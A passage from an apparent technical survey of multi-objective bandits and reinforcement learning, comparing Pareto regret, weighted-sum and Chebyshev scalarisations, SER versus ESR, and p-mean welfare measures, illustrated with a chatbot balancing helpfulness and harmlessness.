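| Spotify, easy | 0.69 | 1,917 | 1,198 | 223,000 | 183,000 | 125,000 |
| KuaiRec, misleading | 8.00 | 4,773 | 2,159 | 28,500 | 50,300 | 19,500 |
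| KuaiRec, friendly | 0.19 | 201 | 48 | 16,700 | 46,700 | 22,700 |
| KuaiRec, easy | 7.53 | 2,856 | 1,789 | 12 | 6,330 | 3,310 |

The new algorithm had the lowest Pareto regret in all six tests, though Annealing-Pareto came close on the misleading and easy KuaiRec sets. On fairness, the new algorithm was best in three tests and beaten in the other three, and it came last of the four methods on the easy Spotify set. In that test, its Pareto regret was 0.69 over a million rounds, but its score on the weakest objective was on average 0.22 per round below the best available. Its fairness regret also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 89,000 around an average of 127,000 on the misleading Spotify set. One would expect these results from an algorithm that commits to a single arm without considering that arm's weakest objective.

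Tuning accounts for part of the new algorithm's advantage in Pareto regret. After trying settings on separate validation data, Guan and Xu ran these tests with confidence margins 10 to 15 times narrower than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the results. They left the rival algorithms at their published settings. In a simulation with the theorem's own margins, the new algorithm's regret was still 5 to 40 times lower than Pareto UCB1's.

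### When an adversary sets the rewards

The search for an easy objective works because fixed distributions make early evidence reliable. In September 2026, Guan and Xu showed that it fails when an adversary chooses all rewards in advance. They define loss as one minus reward, and measure how easy an objective is by the lowest total loss of any arm on it. L₀ is the loss on the easiest objective. With a single objective, known algorithms have less regret when this loss is small. With at least two objectives and four arms, however, every algorithm has a worst-case Pareto regret of at least order

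min{T − L₀, √(N·(T − L₀))}.

This expression grows as L₀ falls, so making the easiest objective easier raises the worst-case regret. T − L₀ is the most reward that any arm can collect on any objective, so with a smaller L₀ the learner can miss out on more reward. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, the square root is 100 if L₀ is 7,500 and 200 if L₀ is zero.

An easy objective doesn't help because the learner doesn't know which one it is. In Guan and Xu's construction for L₀ = 0, half the arms are, say, red and half blue. During a short opening phase, red arms give a reward of (1, 0) and blue arms give (0, 1). The adversary has secretly picked one colour to be good afterwards. If it is red, red arms keep giving 1 on the first objective, while blue arms now give 0 on it. On the second objective, red arms give 1 about half the time, except for one hidden red arm that does so slightly more often.

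The opening rounds reveal nothing about which colour is good, so with probability at least one half the learner spends at least half of them on the wrong colour. The learner can never recover the resulting loss on the first objective, because the hidden arm earns the maximum there in every round. On the second objective, the learner has to find the hidden arm among nearly equal arms, which is the standard hard bandit problem. With a small but fixed probability, it falls behind the hidden arm there too, by more than it could have gained in the opening rounds. The hidden arm is then ahead of the learner on both objectives, so the Pareto regret is positive.

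If the learner knew which objective was easy, it could play an arm until it gave a reward below 1 on that objective, then drop it and try another. It would lose at most one point for each arm it dropped, so at most N − 1 points in total, however long it played.

Without that knowledge, the learner can still match the lower bound by fixing any objective in advance. No arm can earn more than T − L₀ on that objective, and the regret of an existing algorithm, Poly-INF, grows with the square root of the product of the number of arms and the best arm's total reward. The reduction turns this into a bound on Pareto regret. If L₀ is unknown, the learner starts with a low guess for the total reward and restarts with double the guess whenever the reward it collects reaches the guess. The bound's constant is 10 if the learner knows L₀ and 100 if it doesn't. With four arms and a constant of 100, the bound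 improves on the trivial limit of T − L₀ only when that limit exceeds 40,000.

The number of objectives doesn't appear in the rate for Pareto regret, whereas rates for hypervolume regret, which scores a whole set of policies, get worse as objectives are added. This difference is to be expected, since a learner can achieve low Pareto regret while ignoring the added objectives.

### What the chatbot may neglect

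A chatbot that always uses A has no Pareto regret and scores 0.2 on harmlessness. One that always uses D scores 0.4 on both objectives and has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 answers. Anyone who gives harmlessness more than 5/7 of the weight, or who judges a chatbot by its weaker score, would still prefer D.

A long list of criteria can look thorough but make Pareto regret almost meaningless, because adding objectives makes it easier to neglect some of them without incurring regret. With ten objectives, a policy that is best on one and worst on the other nine has no Pareto regret. If all arms tie on one objective, Pareto regret on the totals is zero for every learner, and by the reduction, a near-tie keeps it close to zero. For example, if the designers add a score for grammar and the four styles differ on it by at most 0.01, any chatbot's Pareto regret is at most 0.01 per answer, regardless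 of its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How far the defence goes

Low Pareto regret is a useful but narrow guarantee. It lets designers evaluate a learner before they agree on how much each objective matters. People who disagree about the value of harmlessness can still agree that B should replace D, because B is better on every objective, and a learner with sublinear Pareto regret cannot keep using D.

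The learner still has to settle on an option, which requires a value judgement. With MO-KS, whoever picks the objective makes that judgement. With the algorithm of April 2026, the outcome depends on which objective has the clearest winner. In the chatbot example, A leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and C leads by 0.4 on harmlessness, so the choice between a helpful chatbot and a harmless one comes down to chance. Neither algorithm is likely to settle on B, the balanced style, because B is not the best on any single objective.

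Low Pareto regret also does not ensure that designers who postpone the choice between objectives will have good information when they make it. An algorithm that commits early collects little data about the other arms. Guan and Xu used their algorithm's final estimates to classify arms as Pareto optimal. On the misleading KuaiRec set, only 42% of the arms classified this way were Pareto optimal, compared with 100% for Pareto UCB1.

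Uniform waste is also a small part of what people would call waste. Suppose the designers find a new style worth (0.89, 0.8). Switching to it from A would lose 0.01 of helpfulness and gain 0.6 of harmlessness, and nearly everyone would switch. But A is still Pareto optimal, so a chatbot that stays with it has zero Pareto regret. Elahi and colleagues study an alternative measure, which counts how often a learner picks dominated arms, but it would not detect this waste either.

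One remedy is to require balance in addition to low regret. Xu (2026), in *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits*, measures how far a learner's choices are from playing all m Pareto-optimal arms equally often:

F = (1/m)·Σ log(T/(m·nₐ)),

where the sum runs over the Pareto-optimal arms. F is zero for perfectly equal play. It is about 4.6 for a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers and uses B, C and D twice each and A for everything else. F splits exactly into a penalty for playing dominated arms and a penalty for imbalance among the rest. Xu's algorithm brings its expected value down at a rate of (log T)/T and keeps Pareto regret logarithmic, provided that small changes in the mean rewards would not alter which arms are Pareto optimal. A learner can therefore have balance without giving up the logarithmic rate.

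Using all arms equally doesn't necessarily balance the objectives, though. If the chatbot uses A, B and C equally, it averages about 0.53 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the designers added eight slight variants of A, each a little less helpful and a little more harmless, using all eleven styles equally would lower average harmlessness to about 0.3. Davoodi and Maghsudi made this objection to Drugan and Nowe's original fairness measure, which also measures balance between arms.

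Their own, stricter proposal lets the learner choose several arms in each round, but for every Pareto-optimal arm, one of those choices must come close on all objectives. Their algorithm achieves this with regret of order T^⅔·(N·log T)^⅓, which is sublinear but grows much faster than log T or √T. The approach suits a system that can show its users several answers. A chatbot that gives one answer at a time cannot come close to both A and C. Even the best mixture of the four styles, an even split between A and C, averages 0.35 below A on helpfulness and 0.35 below C on harmlessness.

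## Regret against weighted sums and Chebyshev scores

If the designers can say in advance how much each objective counts, they can combine the objectives into one score and measure the learner's shortfall on it, which is its scalarised regret. The simplest such score, or scalarisation, is a weighted sum. With weights λ, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [max over arms a of λ·μ(a) − λ·μ(aₜ)],

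where μ(a) lists arm a's mean rewards and λ·μ(a) is their weighted average. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, styles A, B, C and D score 0.55, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.4. A and C add nothing to the regret, B adds 0.05 per answer and D adds 0.15.

Any algorithm for ordinary bandits can keep this regret low, because the learner can treat the weighted average as its only reward. For the confidence-bound algorithm with α = 3, the regret is at most about 2,216 after a million answers, or 0.002 per answer. This bound is higher than the 500 for helpfulness alone because B trails the winners by only 0.05, so the algorithm needs more answers to rule B out.

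### Why no weighted sum selects B

Equal weights rank B below both A and C, and no other weights rank B first. If helpfulness has weight λ, A scores 0.2 + 0.7λ and C scores 0.9 − 0.7λ. These scores add up to 1.1, so the higher one is at least 0.55, while B scores 0.5 whatever the weights. B is Pareto optimal among the fixed styles, but on a graph of the two objectives it lies below the straight line from A to C, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line.

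A weighted sum can miss a Pareto-optimal arm even where the front curves inward only slightly. Drugan and Nowe give an example with four Pareto-optimal arms at (0.55, 0.50), (0.53, 0.51), (0.52, 0.54) and (0.50, 0.57). The third arm lies only 0.002 below the line between the first and the last, but no weights select either it or the second arm. A learner with sublinear scalarised regret therefore plays these two arms in a share of rounds that tends to zero, whatever its weights.

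The problem disappears when the chatbot may randomise. An even mixture of A and C dominates B, so a designer should no longer want to find B. The value vectors of stochastic policies form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal point of such a set maximises some weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with stochastic policies, the maximisers over all strictly positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. Allowing zero weights adds the policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal. With deterministic policies, weighted sums may miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

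### One set of weights, many policies

Even when a weighted sum can reach every policy, it may not let designers choose a particular one. When the chatbot may randomise, every point on the edge from A to C scores 0.55 under equal weights, so the weights don't determine which one the learner finds. Under any other weights, the best policy is pure A or pure C. Designers who want (0.62, 0.48) therefore cannot specify it with a weighted sum, because a helpfulness weight of 0.5 allows the whole edge and a weight of 0.51 always gives A.

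Training a language model usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which gives each set of weights a single solution. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for this solution in the bandit case. Each arm's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(λ·μ(a)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference chatbot uses the four styles equally often and β is 0.1. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises expected helpfulness from 0.53 to 0.69, but raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 only raises expected helpfulness from 0.88 to 0.89. Because of the penalty, the chatbot also still uses the dominated style D for 8% of its answers when the weights are equal.

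Evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced policies. The SURF algorithm, from Jiang and colleagues, trains a policy at each of several weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, moves the weights to even out those distances, and repeats. On Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades treasure against travel time, the longest gap between neighbouring policies was 17 times the shortest with even weights and 1.45 times with SURF. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest fell from 5.9 with even weights to 2.9 with SURF, although the second figure had a standard deviation of 5.4.

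### The Chebyshev score

The Chebyshev score (also spelled Tchebycheff) gives finer control. It measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best achievable value on each objective. Each shortfall is multiplied by its weight, and only the largest product counts:

score(π) = maxᵢ λᵢ·(V*ᵢ + ι − Vᵢ(π)).

Here Vᵢ(π) is the policy's value on objective i, V*ᵢ is the highest value any available policy achieves on it, and ι is a small positive constant. Lower scores are better, and regret is the amount by which a policy's score exceeds the lowest one available. The chatbot's ideal point is (0.9, 0.9). With equal weights and without ι, the scores are as follows.

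| Style | Shortfall in helpfulness | Shortfall in harmlessness | Chebyshev score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

B now wins, and does so for any helpfulness weight between 4/11 and 7/11. Even D, which B dominates, beats A and C, because the score depends only on the worst weighted shortfall. Choosing this score therefore means preferring balance.

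If mixtures are available, the best one uses A with a probability equal to the helpfulness weight, because this makes the two weighted shortfalls equal. A weight of 0.6 gives A 60% of the time and yields values of (0.62, 0.48), which no weighted sum could single out. The probability matches the weight exactly because the example is symmetric, but the weights also control which policy is chosen in the general case. Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a set of weight vectors that reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, and that for each vector in this set, all minimisers of the Chebyshev score have the same values on every objective.

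They also show that the policies that minimise the Chebyshev score for some strictly positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto optimal ones, whether or not policies may randomise. Every weakly Pareto optimal policy minimises the score when each weight is inversely proportional to the policy's shortfall on that objective, which makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. A policy with a lower score would need a smaller shortfall on every objective, which weak Pareto optimality rules out. The constant ι keeps the shortfalls above zero, so these weights are always defined.

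The drawback is that some minimisers may be dominated. Suppose the chatbot also has a fifth style at (0.9, 0.1), which A dominates, and that ι is 0.1 and the helpfulness weight is 0.95. Helpfulness alone then determines the scores of both styles, so both score 0.095 despite their difference in harmlessness.

### How TchRL minimises the score

Minimising the Chebyshev score is harder than maximising a weighted sum because the objective that determines the score can change abruptly. The largest of several numbers equals their highest possible weighted average, so Qiu and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average that uses a second set of weights, w. Their algorithm, TchRL, runs for T rounds and adjusts w as it learns.

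1. Multiply each wᵢ by exp(η·λᵢ·(estimated shortfall on objective i)), where η is a step size, and rescale the results to sum to one. This moves weight towards objectives with large weighted shortfalls.
2. For each objective, find the policy that looks best on that objective alone. These policies provide estimates of the ideal point.
3. Find the main policy, the one that looks best on a weighted sum with weights wᵢλᵢ.
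4. Run all of these policies for one episode each and add the results to the data.

All the value estimates include an exploration bonus. After the last round, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the T main policies at random and follows it for a whole episode.

With equal λ and known scores, the chatbot's main policy could start as A. Harmlessness then has the larger shortfall, so its weight rises and C becomes the main policy in the next round, which restores equal weights. The main policies keep alternating, so the returned mixture is half A and half C, with a score of 0.175. TchRL never uses B as a main policy, because each main policy maximises a weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

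With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the returned mixture exceeds the best possible score by at most order

√(H⁴S²N·log(dSNHT/δ)/T),

for H steps per episode, S states, N actions and d objectives. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√T. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, reducing it to 1 point takes about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 100,000 episodes for the best algorithms with one reward. The extra factor of H·S comes from simpler exploration bonuses. The number of objectives matters little for the rate, although each additional one costs an extra episode per round.

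This bound applies to the mixture that TchRL returns, not to regret during learning. With two objectives, two of every three episodes during learning run a policy that pursues a single objective. A chatbot that learned this way would often give users answers chosen for helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone.

TchRL also has to start again for every new set of weights. A second version first explores where its estimates are most uncertain, then uses the stored data to compute a policy for any weights. The exploration takes about H² times as many rounds as a run of TchRL but happens only once. With two objectives and 10 steps per episode (H = 10), it takes about as many episodes as running TchRL, which uses three episodes per round, for 33 sets of weights.

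### Smoothing the maximum

Sudden changes in which objective counts also cause trouble for gradient-based training, where *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) attributes slow convergence to them. The smooth Chebyshev score, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the maximum with

μ·log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ·(V*ᵢ + ι − Vᵢ(π))/μ).

In this formula μ is a smoothing parameter, not a mean reward. The smoothed score is never below the ordinary score and exceeds it by at most μ·log d. Every shortfall now affects the score, so A always beats the dominated style at (0.9, 0.1). Qiu and colleagues prove that, for stochastic policies and strictly positive weights, the minimisers are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies.

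Deterministic policies need a small μ. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum as μ grows. Among the four fixed styles with equal weights, B wins only while μ is below about 0.6, and A and C win above that. With mixtures, smoothing makes the best mixture change more abruptly as the weights change, as the table shows for three scores.

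| Weight on helpfulness | Share of A, weighted sum | Share of A, Chebyshev | Share of A, smooth (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| 0.5 | any | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | almost 100% |

The smooth version of TchRL changes only the update of w. The error from that update shrinks as 1/(μT) instead of 1/√T, but the error from exploring the environment still shrinks as 1/√T and dominates the total.

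Qiu and colleagues also state that, when μ is small enough, all Pareto-optimal minimisers for a given set of weights have the same values, even among deterministic policies. A chatbot with only styles A and C is a counterexample, because with equal weights the two styles have the same smooth score for every μ but different values. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves the result only for stochastic policies, for any positive μ, and leaves deterministic policies to future work. It also extends the smooth score to problems with safety limits by measuring the ideal point among safe policies only, and its algorithm keeps the 1/√T rate.

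### Weights mean nothing without units

Equal weights have treated the two objectives equally so far only because both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the designers score harmlessness from 0 to 2 instead, without changing the chatbot. Equal weights then give the following results.

| Style | Scores after doubling | Weighted sum | Chebyshev score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.65 | 0.70 |
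| B | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| C | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| D | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

C now beats A clearly on the weighted sum, where they had tied, and replaces B as the winner on the Chebyshev score. To restore the original rankings, the designers would need to give helpfulness a weight of 2/3 and harmlessness 1/3. A weight is therefore an exchange rate between two units, and "equal importance" is undefined until someone specifies how much helpfulness is worth one point of harmlessness. As Li and colleagues note in their paper on exact Pareto fronts, an objective with a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

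A common remedy is to normalise each objective, for example by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range. This cancels the doubling and restores the tie, but it makes the exchange rate depend on which options are available. Suppose the chatbot gains a reckless style worth (1, 0). The range of helpfulness grows from 0.7 to 0.8 and that of harmlessness from 0.7 to 0.9. With equal weights on the normalised scores, A now scores about 0.55 and C scores 0.5, so the new style breaks the tie between them even though it does not win.

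The ideal point has the same weakness. Adding the reckless style moves it from (0.9, 0.9) to (1, 0.9). Under equal weights and the original units, the best mixture then uses A for 57% of answers instead of 50%, even though it never uses the reckless style. In practice, the learner also has to estimate the ideal point. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* rescales returns by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training and fixes the ideal point slightly above 1. This keeps the target stable, but the relative weight of the objectives in their original units changes whenever training produces a new lowest or highest value. Drugan and Nowe instead measure upwards from a low reference point, just below the worst value of any optimal arm on each objective. In their four-arm example, a reference point of (0.495, 0.495) makes all four arms reachable,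 but they warn that this depends on the point chosen.

Scale problems also affect language-model training. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model learned from two rewards, one for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers and one for its confidence. When the rewards were added, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates, purely because of its scale. The paper therefore normalised each reward separately among the answers to the same prompt, then gave each a weight of 0.5. This normalisation divides by the spread within the group, so if one reward were for harmlessness, a difference of 0.01 between nearly identical answers could count as much as a difference of 0.3 among answers to another prompt.

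Even after normalisation, the weights may not produce the intended priorities. *GDPO* (2026) reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it regardless of the weights. The paper proposes granting the easier reward only when the model also does well on the harder objective. With this change, adjusting the weights had a more predictable effect.

### Scalarisations in practice

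The theory favours Chebyshev scores when policies are deterministic, but experimental results are less clear. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compares three methods in two small environments. Two of them use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. One picks actions by a weighted sum and the other by a Chebyshev score. Shah and Jeewa trained both once for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, which gave 11 settings for two objectives and 64 for three. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of non-dominated value vectors for each action and needs no weights. All results are averages over ten trials.

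The first environment was a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal solutions and a front that curves inwards, so weighted sums miss the solutions in the middle. Hypervolume measures the region that the solutions found dominate, and the distance column shows how far the true front lies from them.

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Distance to true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 | 4.12 |
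| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 | 3.61 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 | 0.14 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, as expected, but still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume. The Chebyshev score found one more solution, although in theory it can reach all ten. The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown front. The weighted sum did better there than the Chebyshev score, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 and 12 solutions against 9 (the article's text gives 14 and 11). Pareto Q-learning could not handle the larger number of states.

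These results reflect how the method uses the Chebyshev score more than the score itself. Q-learning picks each action by its future rewards, which works for weighted sums because they add up over time, but the largest shortfall does not add up this way. Suppose a conversation has two replies and the first used style A. A Chebyshev score with equal weights, applied only to the second reply, selects B, for a total of (1.4, 0.7). Choosing C would give (1.1, 1.1), which has a better Chebyshev score over the whole conversation. Coarse weights may also have skipped some solutions. TchRL avoids the first problem because its main policies maximise weighted sums, but it needs randomisation to reach the points between them.

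Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026), in *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address the deterministic case with a new Bellman operator. A Bellman operator updates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow, and theirs also takes the weights as an input and draws on the Chebyshev score. They prove that its estimates never fall below the true front and move steadily towards a set that covers it. From these estimates they extract a deterministic policy for any given weights that is guaranteed to be approximately Pareto optimal. A method of this kind could return B, but TchRL cannot.

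The choice of scalarisation matters more when the objectives conflict more strongly. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev scores to improve harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent. On one security benchmark, the search began with two harnesses on the front and ended with only one, which was best on both objectives. A weighted sum with positive weights and a smooth Chebyshev score would therefore both have selected it.

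## Utility of the average or average of the utility

The Chebyshev score is a nonlinear utility, and TchRL applies it to a policy's expected values. A designer could instead apply the utility to each outcome and then average the results. Write G for the list of totals from one run of a policy, such as one answer or one conversation, and u for the utility. The two options are

- scalarised expected return (SER), u(E[G]), which averages first, and
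- expected scalarised return (ESR), E[u(G)], which applies the utility first.

For example, suppose the utility is the lower of the chatbot's two scores and each style always gets exactly its listed scores.

| Policy | SER | Regret under SER | ESR | Regret under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between A and C | 0.55 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always D | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
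| Always A | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The coin is the best available policy under SER, but under ESR it is no better than always using A, because every answer it produces scores 0.2 on one objective. B is best under ESR because no other style has a higher lowest score and mixing styles only averages their lowest scores.

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. No other kind of utility guarantees this for every policy. If the utility is concave, meaning that spreading outcomes out around their average never raises the average utility, a policy's ESR is at most its SER. A high ESR therefore implies a high SER, but low regret under ESR does not imply low regret under SER. For example, B has no regret under ESR but some under SER, where the benchmark is higher.

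SER suits people who care about balance over the long run, while ESR suits those who need an acceptable result each time. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. Both criteria matter for a chatbot, because its operator may track monthly averages, but a safe answer to one user does not undo a harmful answer to another.

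Calculating ESR also requires more information than a value vector contains. Suppose that B's answers scored (0.9, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.9) the other half. B's value vector would still be (0.5, 0.5), but its ESR would be 0.1. The Pareto front of value vectors is therefore not enough to determine which policy is best under ESR. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that two users with the same nonlinear utility can prefer different policies if one applies it to averages and the other to single outcomes.

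### Utility of each single reward

Mertens and colleagues describe a third option, returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), which applies the utility to the reward at every step and adds up the results. It differs from ESR only when a run has more than one step. In the table, each conversation has two replies, and the utility is the lower score.

| Policy | SER | ESR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
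| One coin toss: A twice or C twice | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B twice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under ESR, a harmless second reply can make up for a risky first one, but RSR does not allow this, which makes sense if a single dangerous reply is enough to cause harm. RSR is also the easiest of the three to learn, because the utility of each step is an ordinary reward, so the regret bounds for one objective apply directly.

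Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that involve toxic substances every day for 30 days. A high dose in one day, a high monthly total and a high long-run average can each do harm. A method for RSR mostly kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skill. By the paper's figures, the most skilled worker then takes in about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold of 25, but about 525 a month, above the monthly threshold of 400.

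The experiment's contrast between SER and ESR is less convincing. The ESR method rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400 a month, while the SER method protected two workers at the expense of the least skilled. But the monthly utility adds up one S-shaped curve per worker, each worth about 0.5 at the threshold and close to 1 well below it. Keeping everyone near 400 is therefore worth about 1.5, while always giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task is worth nearly 2 under both SER and ESR. The ESR method probably failed to find the best policy under ESR, so the difference may come from the algorithms as much as from where the utility is applied.

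### p-means

The lower of two scores is an extreme member of a family of utilities called p-means. For d positive scores x₁, …, x_d, the p-mean is

M(x, p) = ((1/d)·Σᵢ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

The power mean of the scores is their average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards −∞.

| p | A or C | B | D | Coin between A and C, under SER |
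|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| −∞ (lowest score) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The lower p is, the more a gain counts on the objective that is behind. At A's scores, a small gain in harmlessness is worth (0.9/0.2)^(1−p) times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. This factor is 1 at p = 1, 4.5 at p = 0 and about 20 at p = −1. Values of p above 1 would favour the objective that is already ahead. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) rules them out using the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which a transfer from the better-off to the worse-off should raise welfare.

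In the chatbot example, p affects which policy is best only under ESR, where B is best for any p below about 0.6 and A and C are best above that. Under SER, the coin is optimal for every p because it balances the objectives without lowering their sum. On a less symmetric front, p would affect the best policy under SER too.

Unlike a weighted sum, Nash welfare gives the same ranking whatever units each objective is measured in. Scoring harmlessness from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every policy's Nash welfare by √2, which leaves their order unchanged. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set. If the designers added 1 to every harmlessness score, A would overtake B.

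Researchers often maximise the sum of the logarithms of the scores instead of the geometric mean. Under SER, this doesn't change which policy is best, but under ESR it can. For example, under ESR, an even chance of a geometric mean of 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.5, which beats a certain 0.4. With logarithms, the same gamble is equivalent to a certain 0.3, so the certain 0.4 is better.

Someone still has to choose p. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2025) proposes computing a small portfolio of policies such that, for every p up to 1, at least one achieves a chosen share of the best possible value. The portfolio's size grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. In a healthcare example with a required share of 60%, three policies were enough. For the chatbot under ESR, B alone achieves at least 91% of the best possible value for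 every p.

### Fairness between rounds

Some papers on "p-mean regret" apply the same formula to a single objective, taking the p-mean over rounds, each of which stands for a different user. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) introduced Nash regret, the case p = 0, and *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (2024) extended it to other values of p. Nash regret is the best arm's mean reward minus the geometric mean of the expected rewards in all rounds. A chatbot that always used A would have no Nash regret on helpfulness, regardless of how harmless it was.

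*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) uses an example from earlier work that shows how strict this measure can be. One arm has a mean reward of 1 and the other a mean of (2e)^(−T), where T is the number of rounds. A learner that tries the bad arm once, in a predetermined round, has a geometric mean of 1/(2e), or about 0.18, however large T is, so its regret is about 0.82. If the learner instead tries the two arms in random order, each of the first two users has an expected reward of about one half, and the regret almost disappears when T is large. Like SER, the measure averages over the random order before evaluating the result, even though one of those two users still gets almost nothing.

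Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts by trying the arms in random order, and switches to a standard confidence-bound rule once one arm has yielded enough reward. With N arms, its regret per round is of order √(N/T) for p between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. For negative p, the bound grows to max(1, |p|)·N^((|p|+1)/2)/√T. With four arms, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls to 0.1 after 400 rounds at p = 1, 1,600 at p = −1 and about 10 million at p = −5. At p = −∞, where only the worst-off user counts, the bound guarantees nothing, because the algorithm has to choose an arm for the first user before it has any information about the arms.

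### Regret for a concave utility

With several objectives and a concave utility, researchers define regret under SER in two ways. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) compares the best achievable utility with the utility of the learner's average outcome over all rounds. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) adds up the shortfalls of each episode's policy. If the chatbot alternates between A and C and the utility is the lower score, its regret is zero by the first definition and 0.35 per answer by the second. Low regret by the second definition is the stronger guarantee because, with a concave utility, a mixture that picks one of the learner's past policies at random falls short by no more than their average regret.

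For bandits, *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (2015) had already proved a regret of order 1/√T per round by the first definition. Sequential decisions are harder because switching from one objective to another can take time. In a simplified version of Cheung's example, a system earns (1, 0) per round in one mode and (0, 1) in another, and each switch takes one round, which earns (0, 0). A stationary policy, whose choice depends only on the current state, must either stay in one mode forever or keep switching at a fixed rate. If it switches with probability 0.01 per round, it averages 0.495 on each objective instead of 0.5, however long it runs. A policy that tracks how long it has stayed in a mode can lengthen its stays over time and approach 0.5 on both. Staying too long unbalances the totals, so the best compromise is about √T switches in T rounds.

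Cheung's algorithm converts the utility into temporary weights on the objectives. Each objective's weight is the rate at which the utility would rise with that objective's average so far, so objectives that are behind get more weight. The algorithm follows a good policy for these weights until they have changed by more than a set amount, or until it has doubled its data on some state-action pair. For smooth utilities, its regret per round over T rounds is of order D·√(ΓSN/T), up to logarithms and factors for the shape of the utility. Here D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, S and N are the numbers of states and actions, and Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. Cheung notes that stationary policies are enough if rewards are scalar, if later rewards count for less, or if every stationary policy leads to a single recurring set of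 states.

Under ESR, memory matters even in short runs. If the utility is the lower of the two totals after two replies, the best second reply is C after A and A after C. Hayes and colleagues note that the usual Bellman equation fails here. It fails for the same reason that Q-learning worked poorly with the Chebyshev score. One solution is to include the total rewards so far in the state. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) then defines each step's reward as the utility of the new totals minus the utility of the old ones. These differences add up to the utility of the final totals, so ESR becomes an ordinary problem with one reward.

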